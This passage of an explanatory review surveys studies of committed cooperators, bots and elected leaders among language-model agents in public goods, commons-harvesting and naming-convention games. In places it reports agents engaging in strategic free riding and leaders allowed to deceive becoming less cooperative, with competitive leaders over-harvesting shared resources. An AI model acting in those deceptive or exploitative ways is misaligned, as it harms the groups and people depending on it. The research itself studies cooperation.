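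Dividing each pool equally drove cooperation to nearly zero. Dividing it in proportion to contributions kept cooperation at about 50%, but inequality was high (a Gini coefficient of 0.65, where 0 is complete equality). A planner trained by reinforcement learning to divide the pools raised cooperation to nearly 100% and cut the Gini coefficient to about 0.3. It protected agents with few links from running out of resources, rewarded those with a moderate number for contributing, and redistributed resources away from those with many.

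Oin and colleagues did not test committed agents, so their results can't show which approach works better. But in their model, unlike most models of commitment, agents can run out of the resources they need to cooperate. An agent with four neighbours needs at least five units, so one that keeps giving and gets too little back eventually cannot give at all.

### Bots that always give among language models

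Language-model agents usually choose by reading a description of the game and its recent rounds, not by learning from payoffs as they play. Their cooperation often doesn't decay, so a committed agent has no decline to prevent. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a ten-round public goods game with eleven open-weight models. Contributions fell for one model, stayed level for three and rose for seven.

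Some models also respond weakly to incentives. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), six players with 40 units each must jointly contribute 120 over ten rounds, or risk losing what they have left. If the other five contribute their fair share of 20, contributing 20 is worthwhile only when the risk is above one half. Most models contributed about 20 at every level of risk, even zero, so a committed agent could hardly influence these models by changing their best response.

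Direct tests of committed cooperators among language models are rare. The clearest is *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Ten agents started with 10 tokens each and played ten rounds. In every round, they chose what share of their current wealth to put into a pot, which was tripled and divided equally. Zero, one or two of the ten were bots that always gave everything. The analysis excluded the bots, so the results show how they affected the ordinary agents. Ordinary agents typically began by giving about 55%, and the last column applies the estimated trends to that starting point.

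| Bots among ten agents | Change in ordinary agents' contributions per round | Contribution in round ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.1 points | 27% |
| 1 | −0.2 points | 53% |
| 2 | +1.2 points | 66% |

Showing everyone's individual contributions, instead of only the average, slowed the decline by 3.1 points a round, about as much as adding one bot. Without bots, GPT-4.1's contributions declined fastest, while Gemini's would have risen by the same estimates.

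The agents also predicted what the others would give. With two bots present, they underestimated the others by about 5 points and gave about 4 points less than they predicted. Hu and colleagues call the second gap strategic free riding, but the total gap of about 9 points follows largely from arithmetic. If the eight ordinary agents all give 59%, each faces nine others who give 68% on average, because two of them give 100%. The eight could close this gap only by giving everything. The pattern resembles the partial matching seen in people.

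Hu and colleagues do not report final wealth, but it can be estimated from the game's rules. Wealth carries over from round to round, so small differences in giving compound. If all ten agents start by giving 55% and cut back by 3.1 points a round, each ends with about 380 times its starting wealth. If one bot keeps the other nine at 55%, they end with about 2,400 times theirs and the bot with about 1,900. The bot is a fifth poorer than the others but about five times as rich as it would have been in the declining group. A smaller multiplier would make commitment much less rewarding.

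In an eleventh round, each agent played once with nine strangers, none of them bots. Agents from groups with bots gave no more than agents from groups without them, except for GPT-4.1 agents that had played with two bots and visible contributions. Hu and colleagues conclude that the agents had complied without adopting a norm. But the agents kept only a short summary of their earlier experience, and they had been told the new game would not be repeated. The test doesn't show what would happen if the bots left a group that kept playing.

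Reasoning models were the ones that responded well to committed cooperators in Jung and colleagues' test. This is unexpected because *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models were the ones that free-ride in public goods games. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) tests the opposite intervention, agents that persistently defect in a five-round prisoner's dilemma. With these agents present, cooperation and average payoffs were lower in all five rounds for each of three models. Those averages include the defectors, so the drop does not show how much the other agents changed.

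### Elected leaders

Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, studied leaders who influence others mainly through words. ICLR 2026 lists the paper under an earlier title, *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Self-Organizing Leadership*. Eight agents harvest a shared resource for up to six cycles. What remains after each harvest is multiplied by a random factor between one and three, up to a limit, and the simulation ends if the stock runs out. A leader proposes a policy, sees what everyone took, reports on it and opens a discussion. Each agent then decides how much to take, and nothing enforces the policy.

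Across GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4% more in total than leaderless groups and survived 128.6% longer. The GPT-4o results, from runs that encouraged honesty, show how much depends on the leader:

| Leadership | Total harvest | Cycles survived (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 |
| Elected, average of three candidate mixes | 179 | 4.5 |
| Permanent, prosocial | 221 | 5.8 |
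| Permanent, competitive | 101 | 1.1 |

Groups with a permanent prosocial leader, instructed to care about the group's reward as well as its own, did better than groups that elected their leaders. Elections helped because voters rarely chose competitive candidates, but the benefit also depended on who stood. When the instructions allowed deception and most candidates were selfish, the total was 122, slightly above the 118 reached without a leader.

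Even the permanent leaders are not strictly committed agents, because Faulkner and colleagues fixed their role and described their values but let them choose their own harvest every cycle. The prosocial leader took about 4.9 units a cycle, and dividing the totals suggests that the group averaged about 4.8 per agent, compared with 7.8 in leaderless groups. The leader's example may explain only a small part of the others' restraint, because the leader also set the agenda and had information that nobody else had. A silent member that always took 4.9 units would help separate the effect of example from the effects of agenda-setting and information.

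Half of the eight agents in the groups with elected leaders were candidates with assigned values, so some of the gain may come from prosocial candidates restraining themselves, regardless of who won. Evidence on which leaders work best is mixed. In a simulated Mars colony that Faulkner and colleagues discuss, less altruistic leaders kept the group alive longer, possibly because they were better at coercing others to contribute.

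*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) let five agents write their own rules for a shared fishery. This raised the chance that all five survived by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but made no difference when there were too few to feed everyone.

### Why a convention tips more easily than a dilemma

Committed language-model agents have had their largest effects on conventions, where agents only need to agree. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), randomly paired agents each chose a name, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Once a population had settled on one of two names, the experimenters added agents that always used the other.

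The share of committed agents needed to convert everyone depended on the model and the name, ranging from 2% with Llama-3-70B (one agent in a population of 48) to 67% with Llama-2-70B. Models tend to drift towards one of the two names even if they show no preference at first, and replacing that name takes many more committed agents. Llama-3.1-70B abandoned its less favoured name without any committed agents.

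Bin Tareaf's results, which come from smaller models, are closer to the 21–25% found in experiments with people. Of the nine models that formed a convention and took part in the test, two switched when 20% of agents were committed, two at 30% and three at 40%. The other two did not switch even at 40%.

With the payoffs above, an agent does better by using the new name only if more than half of its partners use it. A committed minority can make the new name look that common to some agents, because agents judge from a few recent encounters. Suppose an agent remembers five partners and follows the majority. At least three of the five will be committed agents about 10% of the time if a quarter of the population is committed, but less than 1% of the time if a tenth is. Each agent that switches makes the next switch more likely, and once everyone has switched, the new convention holds without the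 committed agents.

In the donation game, by contrast, no number of unconditional cooperators makes cooperation the best response. They also lose points whenever a partner defects, whereas committed agents in the naming game lose points only until the others convert. The stag hunt, where Cardillo and Masuda found a critical mass, is more like a convention in this respect.

Tipping a convention need not benefit anyone. The two names were equally good, so total welfare was the same before and after, apart from losses during the transition. The same mechanism could move a population from a good convention to a bad one.

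### What an instruction guarantees

The bots in Hu and colleagues' experiment were programmed to give everything. Telling a language model to be generous is a weaker commitment, although it may be enough in simple games. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), agents followed the strategies they were given for ordering cheap or expensive meals. These agents included "reluctant cooperators", which changed their behaviour only after punishment.

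Faulkner and colleagues' leaders were less uniform. GPT-4o leaders instructed to be prosocial took 4.1 to 4.9 units a cycle whatever the mix of candidates, so that instruction worked consistently. Competitive leaders took about 11 units in mixed groups and 35 as sole leaders. Altruistic leaders became less cooperative in discussion when their instructions allowed them to deceive.

Small changes to the prompt can also change an agent's behaviour a great deal. Bin Tareaf found that in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, swapping the order of the two actions in the prompt lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points, and asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step lowered its cooperation by 99 points. These agents were not told to cooperate, and such an instruction might have made them steadier. But a designer who needs a contribution in every round would do better to have a program make it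 and leave only the discussion to the model. The program could also follow a reciprocating rule.

An instruction also lasts only while it stays in the text the model reads. We can learn little from these experiments about whether a model would keep following an instruction under prolonged exploitation, because the games were short. Hu and colleagues' agents played ten rounds and Faulkner and colleagues' played at most six cycles, so both games were far shorter than the month-long experiment in which some early cooperators gave up.
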